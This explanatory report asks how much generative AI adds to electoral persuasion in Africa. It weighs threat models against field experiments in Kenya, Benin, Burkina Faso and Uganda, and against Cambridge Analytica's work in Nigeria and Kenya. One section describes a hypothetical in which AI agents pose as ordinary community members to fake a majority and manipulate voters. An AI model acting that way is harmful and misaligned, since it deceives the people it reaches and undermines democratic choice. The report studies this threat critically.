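# What African elections show about the risk of AI persuasion

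## What is being tested, and against what baseline?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and people soon began to worry that campaigns, governments or foreign states would use it to change more votes than they could before. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a large survey of AI researchers in which 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information, and 79% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

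African elections offer a way to check this. Political consultancies have sold data-driven campaigning in Africa, governments and foreign states have run covert operations there, and social media companies moderate content weakly in many African countries and languages. *African Democracy in the Era of Generative Disinformation* (Okolo, 2024) estimates that 36 African countries were due to hold general or presidential elections between 2023 and 2025. AI-generated material appeared in several of these elections.

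Persuasion here means a change that a message causes in what someone believes, prefers or does. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape opinion that hides who is behind it or how much support it has. The two only partly overlap. A party can try to persuade voters openly, with its name on a billboard, while a network of fake accounts that floods a hashtag to drown out protesters is an influence operation even if it persuades nobody.

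### Marginal uplift

An operation that used AI and reached millions of people is weak evidence about AI's contribution, because the same people with the same money might have reached nearly as many without it. The relevant measure is marginal uplift, which is the result an actor gets with AI minus the result the same actor would have got by spending the same money on the best available method without AI.

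Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a party's backers have $100,000 for covert social media content. Without AI, they spend $20,000 on writers and designers and $80,000 on advertisements and paid influencers. Each dollar spent on distribution reaches 25 people, so the content reaches 2 million. One in 500 of them switches to the party, which gains 4,000 votes. With AI, the writing and design cost $2,000, and the remaining $98,000 reaches 2.45 million people and wins 4,900 votes at the same rate of persuasion. The uplift from AI is 900 votes, because the other 4,000, more than four-fifths of the total, would have been won without it. A journalist could still truthfully report that an AI-driven operation had reached almost two and a half million people and won over nearly 5,000 of them.

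The gain from cheaper content also has a ceiling. If production takes a share *s* of the budget, making it free multiplies the money left for everything else by at most 1/(1 − *s*). With *s* = 0.2 the factor is 1.25, so these backers could never gain more than 1,000 votes from cheaper content. With *s* = 0.8 the factor would be 5. The ceiling therefore depends on the share of their budget that operators spent on production before AI. To exceed it, AI would have to improve something other than cost. If AI-written messages won one person in 400 instead of one in 500, the operation would yield 6,125 votes and the uplift would rise to 2,125.

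Uplift also varies by actor. A small foreign group with no Hausa speaker, or with nobody who can imitate a candidate's voice, may have a baseline close to zero, so almost everything it achieves with AI is uplift. Uplift can also be negative if audiences recognise the material as AI-made and think worse of whoever sent it. If rival parties all adopt the same tools, each may do better than if it alone had gone without them, while the election result stays roughly the same.

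### From a message to an election result

A message passes through seven steps before it affects who governs. Someone makes it (production) and spreads it by posting it, buying advertisements or giving it to chat group administrators (distribution). It reaches someone's screen or radio (exposure), and that person takes it in (attention). They revise a belief or preference (change of belief), then vote differently or stay at home (vote), and enough people do so to change the winner (outcome).

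The losses at each step multiply. If a tenth of the people exposed pay attention, a twentieth of those change their minds and a tenth of those vote differently, a million exposures yield 500 changed votes. In a two-candidate race, 500 people who switch sides can overturn a lead of just under 1,000. Producing ten times as much content changes none of these figures if the number of people exposed stays the same.

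Most kinds of evidence cover only part of the chain. Post counts measure production, and view counts measure exposure at best. In survey experiments, researchers pay participants to read a message or talk to a chatbot. The payment more or less guarantees attention, so these experiments begin at that stage and usually end at belief. Their results are often given in points on a 0 to 100 attitude scale, where a five-point shift does not mean that five voters in a hundred have changed sides. Field experiments, which randomly assign real voters or villages to receive a message or not, can measure effects as far as the vote.

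For influence operations there is a standard yardstick, the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of such operations, proposed in 2020. It runs from 1 to 6 and rates an operation by how far its content spreads beyond its own accounts:

| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays within one community on one platform |
| 2 | It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without catching on |
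| 3 | It spreads among several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | It leaves social media, and mainstream news outlets repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities or other very prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It sets off a policy response or some other concrete action, or carries a call for violence |

The scale mostly measures distribution and exposure. A high rating means that outsiders picked up the material, even if few of them believed it, and using AI doesn't change the rating. An operation that gets national radio to repeat a false caption on an old photograph belongs in category 4, while an ingenious AI network whose accounts interact only with each other in one part of one platform belongs in category 1.

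### Where AI is supposed to help

A threat model is an account of who would use AI, how, on whom, and what harm would follow. Five recur in the debate.

The simplest model is that AI makes content easy to mass-produce. Benabid (2026), in *Disinformation in the Age of "AI" in Africa*, describes how a few instructions now turn one narrative into many formats, languages and registers for different audiences. This only makes production easier, so to predict anything about votes, the model must also assume that a shortage of content was holding operators back.

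Deepfakes are audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. They too enter at the production stage, but people fear their effect on belief, since voters tend to trust what they seem to see and hear. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* lists last-minute attempts to deter people from voting and invented events involving a candidate that are difficult to debunk. The baseline for a deepfake is the cheapfake, which is misleading media made without AI by editing, miscaptioning or reusing old material.

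Microtargeting means sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them. Campaigns did this long before ChatGPT, but they could not afford to write a separate text for every voter. AI removes that cost. The supposed gain is again in changing what voters believe, and it exists only if a message tailored to the individual persuades better than the best single message for everyone.

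A persuasive chatbot goes further by answering each voter's own objections. Talking to one shifts opinions in experiments, but Simon and Altay point out that the researchers paid people to have the conversations.

In the newest model of an influence operation, groups of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) pose as ordinary members of online communities. They would spread messages themselves and try to change beliefs by faking a majority, because people who think everyone around them holds a view tend to conform or keep quiet. Benabid considers this the most troubling development of recent years, but *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) finds no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous groups are running influence operations at scale.

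| Threat model | Step at which AI should help | What should be observable if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap mass content | Production | Operations reach more real people per dollar after adopting AI; groups with little money begin to matter; content appears in languages that operators used to skip |
| Deepfakes | Production, then belief | AI fakes travel further or convince more people than cheapfakes on the same theme; forgers abandon cheapfakes; the damage clusters in the last days before a vote |
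| Microtargeting | Belief | Tailored messages beat the best single message, and by more where the data on voters are better |
| Persuasive chatbots | Belief | A conversation moves people more than an advertisement or a canvasser at the same cost; the effect lasts until polling day; voters talk to the bot unpaid |
| Groups of AI agents | Distribution and belief | Long-lived fake accounts win real followers with very few staff; members of infiltrated groups misjudge what the majority thinks and move towards it |

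Every entry in the last column is a comparison, so finding AI-made posts in an election, however many, does not confirm any of them. Simon and Altay sort the common arguments into six. One of these, that realistic fakes may lead people to doubt genuine recordings, is not in this table, and that harm could occur without changing any votes.

### Who expects what

In 2024 Okolo, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, concluded that AI-generated disinformation "poses severe threats to African democracy" and that the first cases were serious indications of what was likely to come. She points to conditions that make African democracy vulnerable. Many elections already suffer from disinformation, unrest, internet blackouts and ballot tampering. Automated moderation works poorly in languages with little digital text to learn from, and platforms have left gaps in their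 checks on audio. People with limited digital literacy spread propaganda unintentionally.

Okolo also collects early cases from Nigeria, South Africa, Senegal, Burkina Faso and Gabon, and writes of suspected and confirmed AI propaganda "influencing electoral outcomes or precipitating coups". The cases don't support so strong a claim, because they show only that people were exposed to the material, and none includes a measurement of votes. She is more careful about the 2023 coup in Niger, where she finds too little evidence to say what part AI played, since most of what people shared was older or conventionally manipulated.

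Two years later Benabid, writing for the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, is more cautious about causes but more worried about the trend. He argues that AI amplifies existing political and ethnic tensions rather than creating them, and that in many countries the main producers of misleading content are domestic politicians rather than foreign states. He sees the danger in AI tools improving faster than institutions. Hardly any African country has a law specific to deepfakes, and courts lack the means to test digital evidence. Platforms usually step in after content has spread, but manipulation peaks in the 48 to 72 hours before a vote.

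Benabid also makes a large concession in accepting that disinformation does not yet need technical sophistication to work, with the stress on "yet". In Niger, recycled images and rumours were enough to shape hostile perceptions of France. His word "multiplier" leaves the size of the effect open, and he does not estimate whether it is nearer 1.1 or 5.

Simon and Altay think people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on election outcomes, and most of their reasons predate the technology. They argue that mass persuasion is hard, citing a 2017 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman that pooled 40 field experiments and estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections at zero. In another American study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal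 effect. Voters already have party loyalties, group identities and material interests, so a new message usually shifts them only slightly and briefly.

They also call attention "the main bottleneck". Content that nobody sees has no effect, and voters in an election are already swamped. People who want false stories already have plenty, so more of them would meet no unmet demand. Better quality helps little, because a cheapfake is good enough for someone who likes its message, and because people judge a video by whether they trust its source, which AI can hardly change. A bad phone video that the BBC shares will count for more than a flawless one from a stranger.

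They add that microtargeting is limited because good data on individuals are scarce and go out of date, delivering messages still costs money, and campaigns tend to stick to familiar methods. After the 2024 American election, the Democratic-aligned group Higher Ground Labs found that most campaign teams had used AI only for low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails and posts and managing event logistics.

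The paper dates from July 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Most of these reasons still hold, because a better model does little to change how much time an audience has, the price of an advertisement or the reputation of a source. The argument is more vulnerable for chatbots, where a more capable system might change people's beliefs directly.

Simon and Altay's argument is also more open to challenge in Africa, because they confine it to broadly democratic systems and much of their evidence is American or European. They accept that AI content could matter more where few other messages circulate, and that a flood of it would be worrying where people are unsure whom to trust and have little control over what they see. Okolo and Benabid would say that this describes many African countries. The two sides therefore agree more about how AI content could influence people than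 their conclusions suggest, and part of their dispute is about how Africans get their political information.

### How messages reach African voters

Radio is the most common source of news in Africa. In surveys of 38 countries in 2024 and 2025, summarised in Afrobarometer's *How Africans get their news is changing*, 59% of respondents got news from radio every day or a few times a week, against 53% for television, 50% for social media, 38% for other internet sources and 13% for newspapers. Regular use of radio for news fell by 10 percentage points over a decade in the 28 countries with comparable data, but radio still reaches women, rural people, the poor and the less educated better than any other medium. Growth in digital news has slowed. Only 6% of respondents had posted about politics or community affairs on social media in the past year.

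Figures for internet access look lower. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) puts internet use in its Africa region at 36% of people in 2025, against 74% worldwide. The worldwide figure for 2026 is 76% (ITU, 2026). Network coverage is not the main obstacle. allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026) reports findings from the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, that mobile broadband networks cover 92% of Africans but 28% use mobile internet on their own device.

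The 36% and Afrobarometer's 50% are compatible because they are calculated differently. ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, counts people of all ages and puts Egypt, Morocco and several other countries in a separate Arab States region, where use is 70%. Afrobarometer interviews only adults, includes some North African countries, and gives each country equal weight regardless of population. Afrobarometer's figure is the better fit for questions about voters.

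These numbers also don't set a hard limit on how many people an online message can reach, because messages on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, can spread beyond phones. Parties in Ghana and Nigeria have campaigned on WhatsApp and opposition supporters in Zimbabwe have organised on it, according to research that Schroeder and colleagues review. Its encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages, so neither moderators nor researchers can see how far a claim has spread. Ohamadike (2026), in *Africa's dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation*, describes one way a claim can get from WhatsApp to radio: someone plays a voice note aloud in a minibus, passengers forward it, a listener sends it to a community radio station, and a producer on deadline airs it unchecked. Ohamadike presents this as a weakness in the system and doesn't count how often it happens.

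The relay would work better for some of the five threat models than for others. Radio can carry a fake recording of a politician or a rumour intact, but a message written for one voter loses its point when a whole district hears it, and a chatbot cannot argue with radio listeners. Low connectivity therefore constrains microtargeting and chatbots much more than it constrains audio deepfakes.

All these averages hide wide differences between countries. Afrobarometer's *Africa's shifting media landscapes* reports that regular use of digital media for news ranged from 14% in Madagascar to 82% in Mauritius in the previous round of surveys. In the latest round, the share of people who consider their country's media largely free ranges from 16% in Congo-Brazzaville to 81% in Tanzania.

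The Tanzanian figure measures perceptions, which can differ from actual conditions. In October 2025 the country's electoral commission credited President Samia Suluhu Hassan with about 98% of the vote, in an election from which it had barred the main opposition party. In Ghana, by contrast, voters moved the presidency from one main party to the other in 2000, 2008, 2016 and 2024. A few thousand changed votes could decide a close Ghanaian constituency. No plausible number would have altered Tanzania's 2025 result, so anyone running an influence operation there would have wanted something else, such as silence at home or a better reputation abroad.

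## How far do campaign messages move African voters?

How much AI could add depends partly on how far ordinary messages already move voters. Researchers have measured this in field experiments in several African countries, using text messages, videos, flashcards and public meetings. Most of these experiments tested truthful messages from senders with no stake in the election, because researchers who intervene in elections generally promise not to lie or take sides. The results are therefore weaker evidence about smears and false rumours than about campaign messages in general.

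### Text messages in Kenya

*Voter Mobilization and Trust in Electoral Institutions* (Marx, Pons and Suri, 2017) reports one of the largest experiments, run with Kenya's new electoral commission before the general election of 4 March 2013. Kenya had disbanded the old commission after the disputed election of 2007, which set off violence that killed more than a thousand people. The new commission wanted people to vote and to trust the result.

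The researchers used 12,160 polling stations, about half the country's total, where more than a quarter of registered voters had given the commission a number on Safaricom, the dominant mobile network. They randomly assigned each station to a control group or to one of three sets of messages. One set urged people to vote, another explained what senators, governors and other officials do, and the third stressed the commission's neutrality and competence. The texts went to every Safaricom number at some stations and to only half of them at others. Recipients got one text a day, in English, for the six days before the vote. The commission sent eleven million texts to just under two million people, or 14% of the electorate.

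At stations where every usable phone number received the texts, official turnout rose by 0.3 percentage points, from a base of 87.7%. The standard error was 0.1 points, so the true effect is probably between just above zero and about half a point. Texting only half of the numbers made no detectable difference. An average station in the study had about 660 registered voters and 400 usable phone numbers, so the gain was roughly two extra voters for every 2,400 texts.

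In a phone survey eight months later, people from the fully texted stations were 2 points more likely to say that they had voted. Some of the gap between the two figures is expected, because official turnout also includes voters who had no phone on the list. But the survey reached only half of the people called, and it relied on self-reports of voting.

The texts favoured neither of the two main candidates, Uhuru Kenyatta and Raila Odinga, and unsurprisingly had no significant effect on their vote shares. A party that texted only its own strongholds would have gained the extra voters, which could matter in a close race. Kenyatta needed more than 50% of the vote to avoid a run-off, and he won 50.07%.

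AI could have saved this campaign little money, because writing a few short texts costs almost nothing compared with sending eleven million. It might have written better texts or translated them into each recipient's first language. The experiment gives only weak evidence of how much wording matters. Simple encouragement raised turnout by 0.3 percentage points and the other two sets of messages raised it by about 0.1, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

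### Why trust fell

The commission had also hoped the texts would improve its reputation, but they reduced trust in it. Eight months after the election, 80% of people in the control group trusted the commission, compared with 3.7 points fewer at fully texted stations (standard error 1.2). This fall was almost twice the rise in reported turnout in the same survey. People at fully texted stations were also 2.6 points less likely to be very satisfied with Kenyan democracy, although this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Support for democracy as a principle did not fall.

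On election day, fingerprint and photograph checks failed, or officials did not use them, at about half of the polling stations that European Union observers visited, partly because stations lacked generators and extension cords. The electronic system for publishing results stalled, and a programming error multiplied the count of rejected votes by eight. Odinga challenged the result in the Supreme Court and lost.

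Marx and colleagues consider four explanations for the loss of trust. One is that the texts made recipients better informed and more demanding, but recipients knew no more about politics than non-recipients. Another is that the texts drew people to the polls who then saw the failures for themselves, but trust fell just as much among habitual voters, whose turnout the texts did not change. A third is that the texts raised expectations and recipients were then disappointed. The researchers can't rule this out, but in its simplest form it implies the same loss of trust however well or badly the election went. Trust instead fell further among ethnic groups whose coalition had lost, and by nearly 7 points more in constituencies that had seen election violence.

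They prefer the explanation that the texts made the commission look well resourced, and therefore capable. When an organisation that can text millions of people then runs a chaotic election, voters are more inclined to suspect meddling.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a voter starts out 80% sure that the election will be fair. An incompetent commission produces chaos nine times in ten, whether or not anyone is rigging the vote. A competent one produces chaos one time in ten if the election is fair and six times in ten if it is rigged. If the voter thinks there is a 50% chance the commission is competent, seeing chaos should lower their confidence in a fair election from 80% to 73%. If the texts have raised the voter's estimate of that chance to 80%, the same chaos should lower their confidence in a fair election to 61%.

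The researchers wrote their model after seeing the main results, so it is plausible but still needs its own test. One prediction is that texts about the commission's fairness should do less damage than the others. They did, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Telling voters how their politicians performed

The Kenyan texts encouraged people to vote, which nearly nine in ten were going to do anyway. The most systematic evidence on changing whom people vote for comes from Metaketa I, a group of coordinated trials. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the combined results. The teams fixed their hypotheses and joint analysis before seeing any data and promised to publish whatever they found. These commitments matter because journals tend to publish experiments that find effects, which makes messages look more powerful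 than they are.

Four of the six completed trials were in Africa, with two in Uganda and one each in Benin and Burkina Faso. The others were in Brazil and Mexico, and a seventh, in India, never went ahead. Each team gave individual voters accurate information about the record of the politician or party in office, by video, flyer, flashcard or text message, within two months of an election. In most of the trials, researchers first asked voters how well they thought the incumbent was doing. Information counted as good news if it was better than the voter's guess and bad news if it was worse. The correlation between voters' guesses and the facts was only 0.05, so voters had a lot to learn from the information.

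The messages hardly changed how people voted. Good news raised support for the incumbent by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 3.2, roughly the range of true effects that the data allow). Bad news also raised support, by an estimated 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5), although it was expected to lower it. No single country showed a statistically significant effect on vote choice. The researchers also reran the analysis in 18,886 ways, and fewer than 1% of the results on vote choice were significant. There was no clear effect on turnout either, although bad news may have brought a few extra people to the polls.

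Dunning and colleagues calculate that their pooled trials could reliably detect an effect only if it changed at least about five votes in every hundred. The pooled confidence intervals make a large effect from this kind of campaign unlikely, but they don't rule out an effect of two or three points, which would be enough to decide many close contests. The researchers add that much larger campaigns might have a greater effect.

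A separate chapter in *Meta-Analysis*, Dunning, Bicalho and colleagues (2019), examines where the messages failed. People who received the information were only 7 points more likely than the control group to answer a question about it correctly, and that difference came mainly from Mexico and one of the Ugandan trials. On average, the information did not change what voters thought of the incumbent's honesty or effort, although people who thought well of the incumbent on these qualities were more likely to vote for them. In the seven-step chain from production to outcome, the losses therefore came at attention and change of belief, not at production, where AI saves the most money.

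The trial in Burkina Faso shows that inattention can't be the only explanation. *Performance Information and Voting Behavior in Burkina Faso's Municipal Elections* (Lierl and Holmlund, 2017) describes a sample of about 1,500 villagers, only about one in seven of whom could read. Surveyors sat down with each person and used illustrated cards to explain nine local services, such as vaccinations, wells and school latrines. Half of the participants also learned how their own municipality had scored on all nine. Surveyors then tested them on what they had heard and corrected their mistakes. When asked about the information, 97% called it credible or probably credible. Immediately afterwards, they voted in a mock polling station, using ballots laid out like the real ones.

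These people had paid attention, believed what they heard and had no time to forget it, but their votes did not change significantly. The estimate for bad news even pointed towards more support for the incumbent. However, the sample was small, and sunlight destroyed the invisible ink that linked some ballots to respondents, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

In one of the Ugandan trials, researchers sent text messages about irregularities in district budgets. Recipients were no better than anyone else at recalling how their district compared with others. The team still found that the messages changed votes for district councillors, though not for the better-known district chairs, perhaps because voters already had views on the chairs. If that were the reason, messages about the most minor officials should work best, but texts about public services had no effect on votes for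 councillors and chairs one level below the district. The result for district councillors also depends on choices that the team had not registered in advance, such as leaving out constituencies where the incumbent had switched parties. Dunning and colleagues made different choices and found no overall effect.

### Where messages did change votes

The other Ugandan trial used videos in which parliamentary candidates presented themselves to voters. These informed voters better, raising correct answers by 12 points. Votes for incumbents did not change significantly, but there were some gains for opposition candidates. The evidence was strongest for candidates who won a minimum share of the vote, which is an awkward way to choose a sample because the videos themselves could have helped candidates reach that minimum. Still, it makes sense that a little-known challenger has more to gain from a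 video than an incumbent with a record. Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster ran a similar experiment in Sierra Leone in 2012, where public screenings of debates between parliamentary candidates won votes for the candidates who performed best.

In Benin, the effect of information about politicians depended on what else villagers heard. *Breaking the Clientelistic Voting Equilibrium* (Adida, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2017) tested videos before the April 2015 legislative election. Each video compared the local member's record in the National Assembly, such as attendance and questions asked, with that of other members. Some villages also heard a civics message on why laws matter to ordinary people, with examples such as a health insurance plan that the assembly had failed to pass. The researchers showed the videos in only one village in some districts and in a dozen in others, and they told audiences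 which was the case.

Learning that the local member had done well made no difference, on average, to the incumbent party's share of the village vote. Good news raised that share by 4.3 points (95% interval 0.5 to 8) when it came with the civics message and the video was widely distributed. It lowered the share by 14 points (interval −24 to −5) in places where only one village saw the video, even with the civics message.

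Adida and colleagues attribute the pattern to what voters expect from a politician. Many Beninese want their legislator to bring money and projects home, and some assume that one who is busy in the assembly is neglecting this, so they hear praise for good attendance as criticism. A village that is alone in voting for a diligent legislator also risks backing the loser and missing out on rewards. This risk is smaller if other villages have seen the same video and might vote the same way.

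The size of these effects calls for caution. About 50 people attended a typical screening, and rural villages averaged about 870 registered voters. If 500 of those voted, a fall of 14 points would mean 70 lost votes, more than the number of people at the screening. Either the news spread well beyond the people who watched, as the researchers believe, or chance differences between villages explain part of the result. Chance is a serious possibility because the single-village group had only 15 villages, and not all of them received good news. The rise of 4.3 points is easier to believe because it amounts to about 22 votes in 500 and is based on many more villages.

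In Benin, showing the videos in public worked no better than showing them on a phone at home. Across the three Metaketa trials that included a public version, good news delivered in public had a large effect on votes, but Dunning and colleagues note that most of that effect comes from a single trial.

An older experiment in Benin came closer to a real campaign. For the 2001 presidential election, Leonard Wantchekon persuaded political parties to vary their appeals between randomly chosen villages. In some they promised local jobs and projects, and in others they talked only about national policy. The local promises generally won more votes. Adida and colleagues cite this work as evidence that Beninese voters value such benefits more than legislation.

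Promising a road or a clinic is a different kind of persuasion from supplying facts. The promise works if voters want what is offered and think the party can deliver it, which depends on the party's record and its chances of winning. AI can help a party write such promises in more languages and for more villages, but it does much less to make them believable.

### Does group loyalty fix the vote?

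A common explanation for weak effects is that Africans vote by ethnic group, region or party, so messages can change little. Kenya in 2013 gives this view some support. According to exit polls cited by Marx and colleagues, 94% of Luo voters chose Odinga, a Luo, and 83% of Kikuyu voters chose Kenyatta, a Kikuyu. Loyalty also affected how people saw the election itself. *The Perils of Building Democracy in Africa*, a summary of the study by the research centre J-PAL, reports that among people who had received the texts, 90.5% of those from the winning coalition's groups trusted the electoral commission, against 64.8% of those from the losing coalition's, a gap about seven times the effect of the texts.

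The same exit polls show that group loyalty has limits. Each candidate had chosen a running mate from another large group, but only 74% of Kalenjin voters and 63% of Kamba voters backed the ticket with their own leader on it.

In Benin, ethnic loyalty seems to have affected how voters responded to information about politicians. *Reducing or Reinforcing In-Group Preferences?* (Adida, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2017) finds that voters rewarded a good record only if the politician belonged to their own ethnic group, and punished a bad one only if the politician did not. Voters were also more likely to remember good news about a politician from their own group, and less likely to remember bad news. If this held generally, a message could strengthen existing preferences but would seldom reverse them.

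When Dunning and colleagues pooled data from the wider set of trials, the effect of information did not vary with whether voter and politician shared an ethnic group or party, or had a patron-client relationship. This test is weaker than it sounds, because detecting a difference between two groups takes even more data than detecting an average effect, and the trials could only just detect a five-point average. Burkina Faso offers a cleaner argument, because ethnic loyalty can't explain the result there. Its parties draw support across ethnic lines and do not usually campaign for particular groups, yet carefully explained information did not detectably move votes there either.

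Some groups vote together for reasons other than loyalty. The villagers Adida and colleagues describe do so because they expect rewards for backing a winner, and they would presumably switch if they thought everyone else was about to. Ghana's regular changes of governing party also suggest that a fair number of voters there can be persuaded by something, whether prices, jobs or the government's record.

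If loyalty fixes votes, no message will do much, whether a person or an AI writes it. But if voters are trying to guess what others will do, a message about other people's intentions could move more votes than one about a candidate's merits. The threat model in which AI agents fake a majority depends on this. Faking a majority within a village is hard, because people there can judge their neighbours' views for themselves. They are less able to judge views in other villages, and in Benin, news about other villages seemed to be what mattered.

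### Effects on turnout, vote choice and trust

All effects in the table are in percentage points. The turnout figures for the pooled trials come from a version of the analysis that adjusts for voters' characteristics.

| Study | Message | Outcome | Effect | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya 2013, Marx and colleagues | Texts from the electoral commission to every listed phone | Turnout, official | +0.3 | Standard error 0.1 |
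| | | Turnout, self-reported | +2.0 | Standard error 0.7 |
| | | Vote choice, official shares | None detected | |
| | | Trust in the commission | −3.7 | Standard error 1.2 |
| Six pooled trials, Dunning and colleagues | Good news about the incumbent | Vote choice | +0.6 | −2.0 to 3.2 |
| | Bad news about the incumbent | Vote choice | +0.4 | −2.8 to 3.5 |
| Six pooled trials, Dunning and colleagues | Good news about the incumbent | Turnout | +0.2 | Standard error 1.3 |
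| | Bad news about the incumbent | Turnout | +1.8 | Standard error 1.2 |
| Burkina Faso 2016, Lierl and Holmlund | Flashcards on local services | Vote choice, mock ballot | None detected | Small sample |
| Uganda, candidate videos | Candidates present themselves | Vote choice | None detected for incumbents; some gains for opposition candidates | Gains depend on which candidates count |
| Uganda, text messages | District budget irregularities | Vote choice | None detected overall; some effect for district councillors | Effect depends on which contests count |
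| Benin 2015, Adida and colleagues | Good news, all versions | Vote choice, official shares | About 0 | |
| | Good news with civics message, many villages | Vote choice, official shares | +4.3 | 0.5 to 8 |
| | Good news with civics message, one village | Vote choice, official shares | −14 | −24 to −5 |

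## Did Cambridge Analytica's targeting work in Kenya and Nigeria?

Most of the field experiments gave large groups of voters the same message. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, sold microtargeting instead. It became notorious in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, a former research director at its parent company SCL, said Cambridge Analytica had harvested the details of 50 million Facebook users. The firm went out of business within months, but by then it and SCL had worked on presidential elections in Nigeria and Kenya.

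Nearly everyone who has described this work had a reason to distort it. Executives exaggerated it to win clients, then played it down when British MPs questioned them. Former employees wanted to expose the firm or distance themselves from it. It seldom matters which of the two companies signed a contract, because they shared most of their staff, as Brittany Kaiser, a former director of business development, told a parliamentary inquiry (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018).

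### Nigeria in 2015

Wealthy supporters of President Goodluck Jonathan hired SCL to help him beat Muhammadu Buhari. SCL confirmed that it provided "advertising and marketing services" but denied receiving or using hacked information, according to Quartz's *Cambridge Analytica tried to sway Nigeria's last elections with Buhari's hacked emails*.

Kaiser described a small operation. A team worked for three weeks from a hotel in Abuja, the capital, and the campaign placed 50 or 60 items in local newspapers, on radio, and on Facebook and Twitter. When the authorities postponed the vote from 14 February to 28 March, the clients would not pay for a longer stay, and the team left before polling day.

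TheCable's *Jonathan's fixers 'hacked' Buhari's medical and financial records ahead of 2015 elections* describes one item from the campaign as a 79-second video of old news footage of killings, set to horror-film music. A narrator asked what Nigeria would look like if Buhari imposed sharia. One former contractor called the work crude voter suppression, meant to scare Buhari's supporters in certain regions. Another said it was a normal campaign in most respects. Both could be right if the video was one item among dozens.

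Accounts differ on how the video spread. Wylie told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that built software for SCL, had distributed it. AggregateIQ said that SCL asked it to promote the video with online advertising and that it refused, according to the committee's *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2018). Kaiser said someone had already "pushed out and used" the material by the time she saw it. None of them said how many Nigerians watched it.

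Wylie also alleged that Black Cube, an Israeli private intelligence firm, hacked Buhari's medical records and private emails for the campaign. Black Cube called this a "flagrant lie", according to The Times of Israel's *Whistleblower*. The committee had a second source for Wylie's claim, but its conclusions referred only to alleged hacking. Kaiser confirmed part of the story. She had introduced the clients to Israeli consultants, who came to the London office with documents from Buhari's campaign, including evidence of hospital visits, and video they had taken inside its meetings. As far as she knew, they were not from Black Cube. ODI's *Influencers and incumbency* reports that another Israeli group, Team Jorge, was involved in disinformation against Buhari that year. It is fairly safe to conclude that somebody infiltrated Buhari's campaign, but less clear who did it or whether they hacked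 anything. Kaiser said the clients found the material useless and that it led to one or two press articles about an American adviser.

Very little of this is microtargeting. A horror video and stolen documents do not require a model of the individual voter, and neither does the method SCL advertised in a brochure quoted in The Herald's *Cambridge Analytica files outline tactics to influence foreign elections*. SCL claimed that it had kept Nigerian opposition supporters from voting by organising "anti-election rallies" in their strongholds on polling day. It did not name the election or offer evidence that the rallies worked.

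### Kenya in 2013 and 2017

On its website, Cambridge Analytica said it had surveyed 47,000 people in person for Uhuru Kenyatta's 2013 campaign, built a strategy on "the electorate's needs (jobs) and fears (tribal violence)", and run a social media campaign to mobilise the young (quoted in Global Voices' *Data and Democracy*). The BBC adds that the firm combined the surveys with online data. African Arguments (2020) dates Cambridge Analytica's incorporation to 31 December 2013, almost ten months after Kenya voted, so SCL presumably did the work.

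The best-known claims about Kenya come from Mark Turnbull, a managing director whom Channel 4 News secretly filmed talking to a supposed client. He said the firm had rebranded Kenyatta's party twice, written its manifesto and carried out "two rounds of 50,000 surveys". He said it then wrote the speeches and staged "the whole thing".

Other evidence supports some of this:

- The party confirmed that it had hired an affiliate for branding, according to Africanews' *Kenya's ruling party says it hired Cambridge Analytica affiliate for branding* (2018).
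- Alexandra Phillips, a former head of media for the UK Independence Party, admitted writing speeches for Kenyatta's team in 2017 as an SCL subcontractor, according to Nation Africa's *Agent in Jubilee's 2017 Jubilee poll victory opens up*.
- Current and former employees told the campaign group Privacy International that the firm had gathered survey data for the 2017 campaign. At least three employees also managed the party's website, as the group reports in Privacy International's *Texas Media Company Hired By Trump Created Kenyan President's Viral 'Anonymous' Attack*.

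All of this is ordinary consultancy. Nobody has confirmed that the firm wrote the manifesto, and "the whole thing" sounds like a sales pitch. Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, told MPs that he and Turnbull had exaggerated and had said what they thought the client wanted to hear (second session, also in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018)). The committee did not believe him, but its doubts were mainly about bribery, entrapment and other dirty tricks, and it did not test Turnbull's claims about Kenya.

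Kenyatta's opponents had reasons to exaggerate too. In late 2017 opposition bloggers published what they said was an internal memo about using "psychological measures" to make the Luo, Raila Odinga's ethnic group, look violent. Global Voices concluded that the memo was a forgery.

### Who made "The Real Raila"?

The most inflammatory material of the 2017 campaign came from a website and set of social media pages called The Real Raila. One video depicting Kenya under Odinga showed a man running past burning houses. Another item claimed he would "remove whole tribes". A sister site, Uhuru for Us, praised Kenyatta. The sites presented themselves as the work of "young Kenyans" and "concerned Kenyans for peace".

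Privacy International traced the attacks to Harris Media, a digital advertising company in Texas that had worked for Donald Trump, though many people assumed that Cambridge Analytica was responsible. The Real Raila website had the same internet address as Harris Media's website and the same visitor-tracking code as several known Harris Media campaigns, and three of the company's employees had worked on it. Plaut (2018) still wrote, after the attacks had been traced, that nobody knew who had produced them.

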